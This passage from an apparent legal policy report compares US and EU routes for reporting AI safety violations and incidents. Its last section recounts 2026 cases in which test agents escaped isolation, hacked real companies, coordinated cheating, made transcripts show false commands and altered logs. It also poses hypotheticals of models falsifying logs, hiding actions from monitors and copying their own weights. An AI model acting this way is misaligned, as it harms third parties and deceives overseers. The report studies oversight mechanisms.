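DIGIT has more freedom than Cal OES to pass reports on. Under the reporting provision published by the New York State Senate, it may send them to "other governmental entities", taking into account how severe the incident was and whether the risk continues, and it must consider sending them to New York's Attorney General where appropriate. EconoTimes reported that the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, so there will be a team to receive them. California's list of permitted recipients includes the federal government but does not clearly include other states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York use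 an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential reports with other states. If it did, California officials might learn of an incident that a developer reported in New York within 72 hours well before California's own deadline.

New York also handles compliance through federal standards better than California does. A developer that complies by meeting a designated federal standard must send copies of its incident reports to DIGIT at the same time as it files them with the federal authorities. Illinois doesn't require these copies, but it accepts a federal standard as a substitute only if the standard also requires independent audits.

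DIGIT may not have many people to read the reports it receives. It got its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office may consider further reporting requirements, including information from developers after an incident (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*). Under such a requirement, a developer might have to explain what caused the event and what it changed, which none of the four items covers.

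In Illinois, a developer's report goes to both the agency and the Attorney General, and both must review it. The report therefore reaches the office that can sue, which may not happen in California. The Illinois Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for a later one. The reporting section gives the public only the agency's form, although the Attorney General may review those reports too. The two offices may pass incident reports to the General Assembly, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, with the same warnings about trade secrets and security as in California.

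Illinois also requires large developers to file a yearly disclosure statement, and the agency must publish a list of those that have done so. An outsider will be able to check the list before arguing that a company's model is covered, although it won't include smaller frontier developers. Large developers must also pay fees that cover the cost of administering the law, so the agency should depend less on the state budget to pay for staff to read reports.

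The annual reports in both states could cover more than California's. Besides incidents that the office has reviewed, each report must include information that the office deems relevant to frontier model safety and any recommendations for changing the law. The reports could therefore mention behavioral misalignment even when it doesn't meet the definition of an incident. DIGIT could write, for instance, that it had received 40 credible accounts of agents falsifying their logs and that none of them met the catastrophic-risk requirement. But it would first have to read reports that the law allows it to ignore, and then decide that they were relevant. An account filed in January 2027 also might not appear in New York's report until a year later, or in Illinois's until two years later.

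## Reporting a developer that breaks its safety duties in the United States

A complaint that a company has broken a rule should go to the California Attorney General, Rob Bonta. The Cal OES portal takes only incident reports and developers' risk summaries, and SB 53 did not create a form for the public to allege violations. Bonta's office has a whistleblower hotline that is older than the act. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the hotline as being for people with information about a company's possible violations of state or federal law. That wording doesn't seem to exclude people outside the company. The office must refer calls to the appropriate authority, and it must keep the caller's and employer's names confidential during its initial review.

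A complaint about a violation can cover conduct that an incident report can't, because the complainant doesn't have to show an injury or a catastrophic risk. For example, a person can file a complaint because a large developer broke its promise to monitor its models for deception.

### What counts as a violation

One section of California's SB 53 lists the punishable failures. Outsiders can check for some of them on a company's website, but others leave no public evidence.

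| Failure by a large frontier developer | What an outsider can check | What only the company or the state can see |
|---|---|---|
| Not publishing a compliant safety framework or transparency report | Whether the document is online and covers the required topics | Whether the redactions were justified |
| Not sending Cal OES its summaries of risk from internal use | Nothing | Whether the summaries arrived |
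| Making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about following its framework | The statement, and any public facts that contradict it | What the company knew at the time |
| Not reporting a critical safety incident | The event, if it has become public | Whether the company filed a report |
| Not following its own framework | The framework, and what the company has published about each model | Test results and the safeguards actually in use |

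SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework but lets it decide what to promise on each required topic, such as the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The developer can also change its promises, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Saving a copy of the version that applied on the day of the alleged breach would therefore help anyone preparing a complaint. Developers must keep the unredacted text of their published documents for five years, so the state can check redactions later.

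Only the Attorney General can sue for these violations, and the size of the penalty depends on severity. The maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft, and the committee lists the cut among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. For the smallest companies it can apply to, which have annual revenue of about $500 million, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The act doesn't specify how to count violations, so a developer that omits a promised safeguard for six months may have committed one violation or many.

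The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called even the lower figure of $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked that companies get at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. The legislature did not grant the 60 days, but it dropped a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030 and given the state a regular check on whether companies follow their frameworks. Without audits, enforcement depends much more on someone noticing a breach and reporting it.

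### The Midas Project and GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the act, accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI classifies and controls dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework requires at that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes them as safeguards against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. The complaint was therefore about behavioral misalignment, and nobody had been hurt.

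An outsider could establish a lot from public documents. The framework contained OpenAI's promise, and Altman's statement showed that the model had reached the relevant category. OpenAI explained in the safety report released with the model why it thought the extra safeguards were unnecessary. But an outsider couldn't see whether OpenAI had quietly applied some of them anyway, and Midas claimed only that the company did not appear to have done so.

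OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards are needed only if high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests and that its internal experts agreed. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

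Midas replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

Whether the framework requires the safeguards for every model in the high category depends on how its text is read, and an outsider can argue that about as well as OpenAI's lawyers can. If the Attorney General accepted Midas's reading that it does, he wouldn't need the test results that bear on whether GPT-5.3-Codex has long-range autonomy. Only OpenAI has most of those results.

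OpenAI's point about ambiguity is also a better defense against a charge of making misleading statements than against a charge of failing to follow its framework. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, so OpenAI could defend what it said about compliance by relying on an honest reading of the framework. The act has no such excuse for failing to follow the framework, so if a court agreed with Midas about what the framework means, OpenAI's good faith would probably affect only the size of the penalty.

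Someone making a similar complaint should quote the exact promise alongside the public statement that conflicts with it, and give the version and date of the framework. It helps to include the company's likely reading of the promise and explain why it fails, since the company will raise it anyway. The complaint should also say which claims are inferences. For example, if the safety report doesn't mention a safeguard, it is an inference that the company didn't use it.

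### What the Attorney General has done since

In February, a representative of the Attorney General's office told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The office does not appear to have acted publicly on the Midas complaint since then.

In September 2026 Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI over a separate matter, the incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and at the end of the month his office subpoenaed the company. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the office was also monitoring the AI industry's broader compliance with California laws.

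In mid-November the California Attorney General sued OpenAI. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) likewise reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigations, and alleges that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

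Johnson does not mention any claim under SB 53. Public nuisance is a much older legal theory that states have used against companies whose conduct endangers a community, and it doesn't depend on the act's definitions. Cal OES had told legislators that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for an incident report, so California is suing over an event that, in the agency's view, OpenAI had no duty to report. OpenAI disclosed the breach itself, but Bonta would need a tip to learn of an event that a company kept quiet. If his allegation about the subpoenas is right, a formal demand for documents may not produce much without help from someone inside the company.

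### Protection for employees

SB 53 protects covered employees, the staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that her information shows one of these, which is a much lower standard than proof.

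She also has to tell someone on the act's list: the Attorney General (whose hotline she may use), a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or a covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

Suppose a safety engineer finds that her company's model often tells customers it has finished work that it never started. This poses no danger of mass casualties, so SB 53 doesn't protect a report about the behavior alone. But if the company's framework promises a deception test before every release, and she knows that managers skipped it for this model, the act protects her if she reports that violation. For most misalignment, an insider's best route is probably to find a commitment in the framework that the company broke and report that.

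Covered employees have fairly strong protection. A developer may not use a policy or contract to prevent a protected disclosure. If it fires the engineer for making one, she can sue without waiting for the Attorney General. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The developer must then show, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The court can grant a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding whether to grant one. If she wins, the court can award her attorney's fees.

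Beginning on January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual report with aggregated and anonymized information about the reports from covered employees that his office has reviewed. The act doesn't require him to count complaints from outsiders, so a complaint like Midas's may never appear in an official total.

### Whether the protections are too thin

Critics say SB 53 promises more than it delivers. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The most important change, which the committee lists among the concessions to opponents, removed contractors from the definition of covered employee, leaving outside testers unprotected. A contractor who tests a model for deception may be the only person outside the company who knows that its published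 summary misstates her results. SB 53 makes the misstatement a violation but does not stop the developer from canceling her contract if she reports it.

The act also departs from the advice of the expert group that Governor Newsom appointed after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047. The group noted that a company may violate its own safety policy without breaking any law, and suggested that policymakers consider protecting "good faith" reports about a wider range of risks. SB 53 makes large developers' frameworks binding, so violating one is illegal. But it applies the good-faith standard only to the anonymous internal channel that large developers must run, and requires reasonable cause from an employee who reports to the state.

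In his statement to the committee, Senator Wiener, the bill's author, pointed to its new ban on silencing or retaliating against covered employees and its new anonymous internal process. Anthropic, which supported the bill, called the protections "clear" and noted that they cover violations of the act as well as substantial dangers. The trade groups opposed the provisions, arguing that California's existing whistleblower law already covers AI safety and that special rules for one industry would cause confusion.

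The trade groups have a partial answer to the critics, because SB 53 expressly preserves the right of employees it does not cover to report violations of the act under the general whistleblower statute. Those employees still lack SB 53's protection for reporting a catastrophic danger when no rule has been broken. The critics have a stronger case on contractors, since the general statute is also written for employees.

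### Speaking to an outside evaluator

In the fall of 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Their case partly concerns whom an employee may talk to. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Wang was a program manager. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

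OpenAI has explained the dismissals only in general terms. On October 9, it said that it had fired the three for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident.

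The researchers give a different account. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni said the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns to the press about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR.

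The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Even if Korbak's account is correct and he told METR more than his managers wanted, SB 53 would probably not protect him, because METR is neither a public authority nor someone inside the company. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI reached the same conclusion about California law in general. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that he knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organizations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. Congressman Greg Casar, by contrast, said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers".

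Bullock's view is defensible, because an evaluator has no public mandate and a leak can do damage. Bloomberg reported that some of the information in OpenAI's investigation concerned the architecture of its infrastructure, which would interest an attacker. A state office at least has legal duties about how it handles the information it receives.

However, the state relies on evaluators more than SB 53's list of recipients suggests. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and disclose in each transparency report the extent of those evaluators' involvement. Those disclosures are less useful if staff are afraid to answer an evaluator's questions. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days of access after the Hugging Face breach, which critics said was too little. In a September letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office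 (2026) raised the possibility that the company had limited the independent audit.

It would probably be enough to make a narrower change that protects employees who answer questions from an evaluator the developer has brought in, within the scope of the agreed work. Companies would still be free to punish leaks to anyone else. Until such a protection exists, an employee who thinks her company is misleading its evaluator should tell the Attorney General, since a false public claim about the evaluation could violate SB 53. Telling METR as well could weaken her position, because the company could cite that disclosure as its legitimate, independent reason for firing her.

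### The Federal Trade Commission

The main federal agency to complain to is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Anyone can file a report through its fraud-reporting website. The FTC doesn't resolve individual complaints, but adds them to a database called Consumer Sentinel, which law enforcement agencies search for patterns.

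The FTC can act on a deceptive claim without proof that anyone was injured, as long as the claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. The deception must be the company's own. A coding agent that falsely reports that it ran its tests hasn't itself broken consumer law, but its developer may have if it advertised the agent's reports as reliable while knowing that they often weren't. A useful complaint would therefore include both the advertisement and the agent's false report.

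The FTC is already investigating AI developers. In early October, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported that an FTC probe of OpenAI and other companies was likely to escalate. Later that month, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

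Duball also notes that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump laid out. A company that advertises such a commitment and then ignores it may be deceiving its customers, even though breaking a voluntary commitment is not an offense in itself. The FTC is also a "federal authority", so SB 53 protects covered employees in California who report to it on the same terms as those who report to Bonta.

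Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to protect AI workers specifically, but it does not appear to have become law. As introduced, the bill would protect independent contractors as well as employees, and it would cover reports of substantial and specific dangers to public safety, even if they did not risk 50 casualties. It would not protect disclosures to a private evaluator such as METR.

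## Choosing among the European AI Office's three channels

Where to send a report in the EU depends partly on whether it concerns a model or a system. A system is a product that people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The model is the trained network inside it, and thousands of systems can use the same model. The EU AI Act has separate rules for the two. People with a professional tie to an AI company can report on either through the whistleblower tool. The complaint tool is open to everyone but covers only some systems. The downstream channel lets companies complain about the provider of a model they have built on.

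### The whistleblower tool

The tool accepts reports and documents in any official EU language. Its secure inbox lets the AI Office ask questions and send updates while the person reporting stays anonymous.

According to the Commission's FAQ, quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), the people professionally connected to a provider are current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders, and members of the company's management or supervisory bodies. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) also includes contractors.

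Neither list mentions outside evaluators, but a tester whose firm has a contract with the developer should still qualify, because the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) describes the tool as open to anyone who learned the information in a professional context, including suppliers. The Initiative (AIWI) supports insiders at AI companies and advised the AI Office while it drafted the tool's policies.

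It is less clear whether staff of deployers qualify, because the Commission's pages are inconsistent. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a summary by Latvia's central bank, says that reports can concern deployers of systems that the AI Office supervises directly. But the office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the system's provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. An insurance clerk whose employer bought a chatbot therefore has a weak claim to use the tool. She loses little by trying, since AIWI expects the office to refer cases outside its scope to national channels.

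Through the tool, the Commission welcomes information on breaches of the Act and on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", according to AIWI. An engineer whose company's model regularly misleads customers could report it without working out which article the company has broken. However, the AI Office can penalize only breaches of the Act, so a report that fits no article may serve only as background information.

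### The complaint tool

A complainant needs grounds to think someone has broken the Act and must supply a name, contact details, the country where the incident occurred, and a detailed description of the alleged breach.

The main restriction is on which systems the complaint can concern. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gives the AI Office exclusive competence over two groups:

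1. systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the model inside them;
2. systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine, such as YouTube, TikTok or Google Search.

ChatGPT belongs to the first group because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the models it runs on. If a travel company builds a booking assistant on an OpenAI model, complaints about the assistant go to a national authority.

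As exceptions to the first group, national authorities remain responsible for AI in products such as toys and medical devices, for safety components of critical infrastructure, for systems used in the administration of justice, and for some systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the tool lists fewer exceptions than the regulation, so complainants need the regulation itself for the full list.

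A complaint must also allege a breach of a rule that applies to AI systems. The Commission excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of model providers, and breaches of other EU laws or national law. Some of the remaining rules do not apply yet. The bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and since December 2, 2026, they have also covered systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI, have applied since August 2, 2026.

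The amendments postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. So a job applicant who thinks a program that ranks candidates was never properly tested can't yet complain that it breaks those rules.

### The downstream channel

Articles 53 to 55 require every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model carries systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

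The Act gives only downstream providers a right to complain about breaches of these duties. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the company must identify itself, fill in a template, sign it and send it by email. It must also explain why it counts as a downstream provider and give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. Under the text of the Act in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 89 Monitoring Actions*, the complaint must also give the model provider's point of contact and the provisions concerned.

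Few companies will want to file a complaint against a supplier they depend on. The Commission keeps the personal data in the file for 10 years after closing it, and the accused provider can access the file when defending itself, according to PPC Land. Draft procedural rules would limit that access to the provider's outside advisers (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Even so, a start-up is more likely to complain about missing documentation, which affects its own product, than about a poor evaluation of whether the model deceives its developer.

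The Commission's page doesn't set a minimum size for the complaining company. A safety nonprofit that offers the public a small app built on a provider's model might therefore be able to complain about that provider's risk evaluations. It is uncertain whether the AI Office would accept a complaint from a group that built its app in order to complain.

### Routes for an outsider with evidence about a model

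Most people outside the industry have no professional tie to an AI company and no product built on its model. They therefore have no formal way to complain that a model provider has neglected its systemic-risk duties, even though these duties are the part of the Act most relevant to behavioral misalignment.

Suppose the engineer who found the falsified log in the water plant example worked in Rotterdam, and Larkfield had made both the agent and the Tern 4 model. The agent would normally fall under the AI Office because Larkfield made both. But this agent controls the dosing of a water supply, so her complaint probably goes to a Dutch authority under the exception for critical infrastructure. Her strongest point, that the model hid its actions from Larkfield's safety monitor, concerns Larkfield's duties under Article 55, which the complaint tool excludes. The whistleblower tool might accept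 her report, but she works for a customer and not for Larkfield.

One possible substitute is the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The panel doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt or that the provider broke a rule. But an alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, which means 31 people if all the seats are filled. The AI Office may then use its investigative powers but doesn't have to.

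The Act gives the public no right to submit evidence to the panel. However, under Article 90 (text at ai-act-law.eu), an alert can include information that the panel has gathered on its own initiative, so an outsider could send her findings to a member. This is probably the best option for a researcher with systematic evidence about a model's behavior, but it is a poor one for the engineer, who has a single pair of logs.

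National authorities are more useful for complaints about systems. If one of them has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach involving a system under the AI Office's supervision, it can ask the office to assess the matter. The office must say within four months whether it will act, and give reasons if it won't. No such deadline applies to the complaint tool, so someone with a strong case about a chatbot may do better by persuading a national authority to make the request. But the office replies to the authority, and the person who raised the case may never see the answer.

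Only the Commission can supervise the models. Under Article 88, national authorities can ask it to use its powers over model providers, but only when they need this for their own tasks. A Dutch authority investigating the water plant's agent could probably make such a request about Tern 4.

An outsider can also write to the AI Office, which may monitor model providers without waiting for a complaint. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in August 2026. A letter with good evidence could influence what the office asks next, but the Act gives the sender no right to a reply.

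### What the AI Office does with a report

The whistleblower tool is the only channel for which the AI Office has published deadlines.

| Step | Whistleblower tool | Complaint tool | Downstream channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Within 7 working days | Reference number after submission | Reference number after submission |
| Whether the AI Office can handle it | Answer within 14 working days | Notice if it is outside the office's remit; no deadline | Notice if it is outside the office's remit or ineligible; no deadline |
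| Feedback on what was done | Within 3 months, or 6 in exceptional cases | None promised | None promised |
| Sharing with others | Identity only with the person's consent | Referral to a national authority only with prior consent | Referral where the law permits |

Three staff members receive all whistleblower reports, according to AIWI, which likes the tool's design but says it can't verify the protections in practice.

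Article 85 requires authorities to take complaints about systems into account, a duty Cal OES doesn't have. But the AI Office doesn't have to investigate every complaint. It can request information and carry out inspections even before it opens an investigation. It may open one if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and must then notify the company. It must send the company its preliminary findings before deciding that the company has broken the Act. The company can offer commitments, which the office may make binding.

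The AI Office must publish these decisions with the names of the parties and any penalties, which is much more informative than California's anonymized totals. However, the amended Act doesn't require the office to publish a count of complaints, so the public might never learn of a complaint that doesn't lead to a formal decision.

The Commission does not appear to have released figures for any of the three channels, and little is known about companies' own reports. A spokesperson confirmed in September 2026 that OpenAI had filed one but would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. The companies' reports presumably had not given it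 a full count.

### Protection from retaliation

Until August 2, 2026, people who reported breaches of the AI Act relied mainly on confidentiality for protection. The Commission warned them that the law would not protect them from retaliation if they broke a non-disclosure agreement to make a report. Some people already had legal protection because their reports also concerned product safety, consumer protection or privacy. Since August 2, the EU Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 law that member states apply through their own legislation, has covered reports of any breach of the AI Act.

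The Directive protects far more people than SB 53. In an overview of how it applies to AI, Koivula and Koch list employees, self-employed people, shareholders, volunteers, trainees, job applicants, subcontractors, suppliers and former workers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. A salesperson who overhears something alarming therefore has the same protection as a safety engineer. An outside tester should be protected too, and a developer that cancels her contract in retaliation would probably be breaking the law.

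A whistleblower doesn't need to be right, as long as she had reasonable grounds to believe her information was true and showed a breach. If her employer fires or demotes her, it must prove that her report was not the reason. If it can't, she can get her job back with full back pay. People who report anonymously keep this protection if someone later identifies them, according to FaceUp, which sells reporting software.

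Unlike SB 53, the Directive also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances. An employee is protected if she has already reported the breach and nobody has taken appropriate action within the time limit, normally three months. She can go public straight away if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. Member states have implemented this part differently, so she should get legal advice first.

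Protection depends on where the person's working relationship is based. An engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract can use the EU tool, but the Directive won't protect her, and SB 53 doesn't protect reports to foreign authorities. AIWI says she may be protected under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program if her information shows that the company misled its shareholders, but she would have to follow a separate procedure for that.

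Protection is uneven even within the EU. In 2024 the Commission found that several member states needed to improve their laws on retaliation and on the subjects people can report. Koivula and Koch, who wrote their overview before August 2026, expected reports to national authorities to have the strongest protection. They were also unsure whether the Directive would cover risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. An engineer who sees an unreleased model evading its controls therefore faces more legal uncertainty than one who sees a public model do the same.

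### What companies must report as a serious incident

Companies' own duty to report depends on the term "serious incident". Article 3 of the AI Act defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of the following:

1. a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
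3. a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
4. serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU's definition is much broader than California's definition of a critical safety incident. The 60 deaths from slightly wrong dosing advice, which California's definition excludes, would count in the EU because a single death is enough. A breach of fundamental rights, such as discrimination, can count even if nobody is injured. A near miss doesn't count, because the event must lead to one of the four outcomes.

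The Act uses the term in two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems and sets deadlines in days. Article 55 applies to providers of models with systemic risk and requires them to report "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which model providers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines for Article 55 reports, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

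| Event | High-risk systems, Article 73 | Systemic-risk models, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

The cybersecurity category matters most for misalignment because it includes a model copying its own weights out of the company. In the hypothetical case of the model that copied itself to a rented server, a company that signed the Code would have five days to report, even if nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived anyone. In California, the copying alone would not be reportable.

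The Act's definition doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so a company that has not signed the Code could argue that it has to report a breach only if it leads to one of the four outcomes. Meta declined to sign in 2025. The Next Web notes that even signatories have no obvious deadline for reporting when a model behaves in ways nobody intended but causes no concrete harm.

Article 55 has applied since August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027, to comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

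Article 73 will have little practical effect until the first high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. From then on, providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision must report serious incidents to the office. The office must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based.

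## Testing the rules on the 2026 cases of models that broke out of tests

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar cases. The OpenAI case is a good test of the reporting rules because it involved serious misbehavior but no injuries. The models cheated, evaded limits and falsified records, and an outside company had to clean up.

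### What happened

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to report the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The agent had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had tampered with its public models and datasets. The company did not know which model had carried out the attack.

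On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been measuring how well they could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off and no direct internet access. The models found an unknown flaw in internal software and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. METR and another research organization, Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behavior at OpenAI's invitation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share at roughly 5%. He reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

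OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations. The models did this without escaping the test environment, because a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, and they mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise.

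In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data and carried on after recognizing that the system was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The third model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. The review missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August.

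Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes that case, like Anthropic's, to a configuration error. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

### Two readings of California's law

The Hugging Face case clearly falls outside three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident, because nobody died or was injured and the known losses are far below $1 billion.

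Many accounts of the law omit its reporting category for models that deceive their developer, which applies even if no harm results. KQED wrote that developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says that none of the summer's incidents triggered the law. Even the California Assembly's briefing for an August hearing on the subject, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes the reporting duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

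Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that this category might apply, but that meeting every element would be difficult. They thought the catastrophic-risk element would be the hardest to satisfy. They were working from OpenAI's short first account, and noted that nothing public showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. OpenAI and the outside investigators published much more on August 26, so the elements are worth going through again.

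### The deception category, with the August evidence

The first element is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. According to Greenblatt, the agents worked out how to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. More than 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts he studied contained false outputs produced this way. The agents also altered some activity logs. But the false outputs were all trial runs that a reader would easily notice, and OpenAI's transcripts did not come from the altered logs. The agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would reject answers obtained by cheating. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

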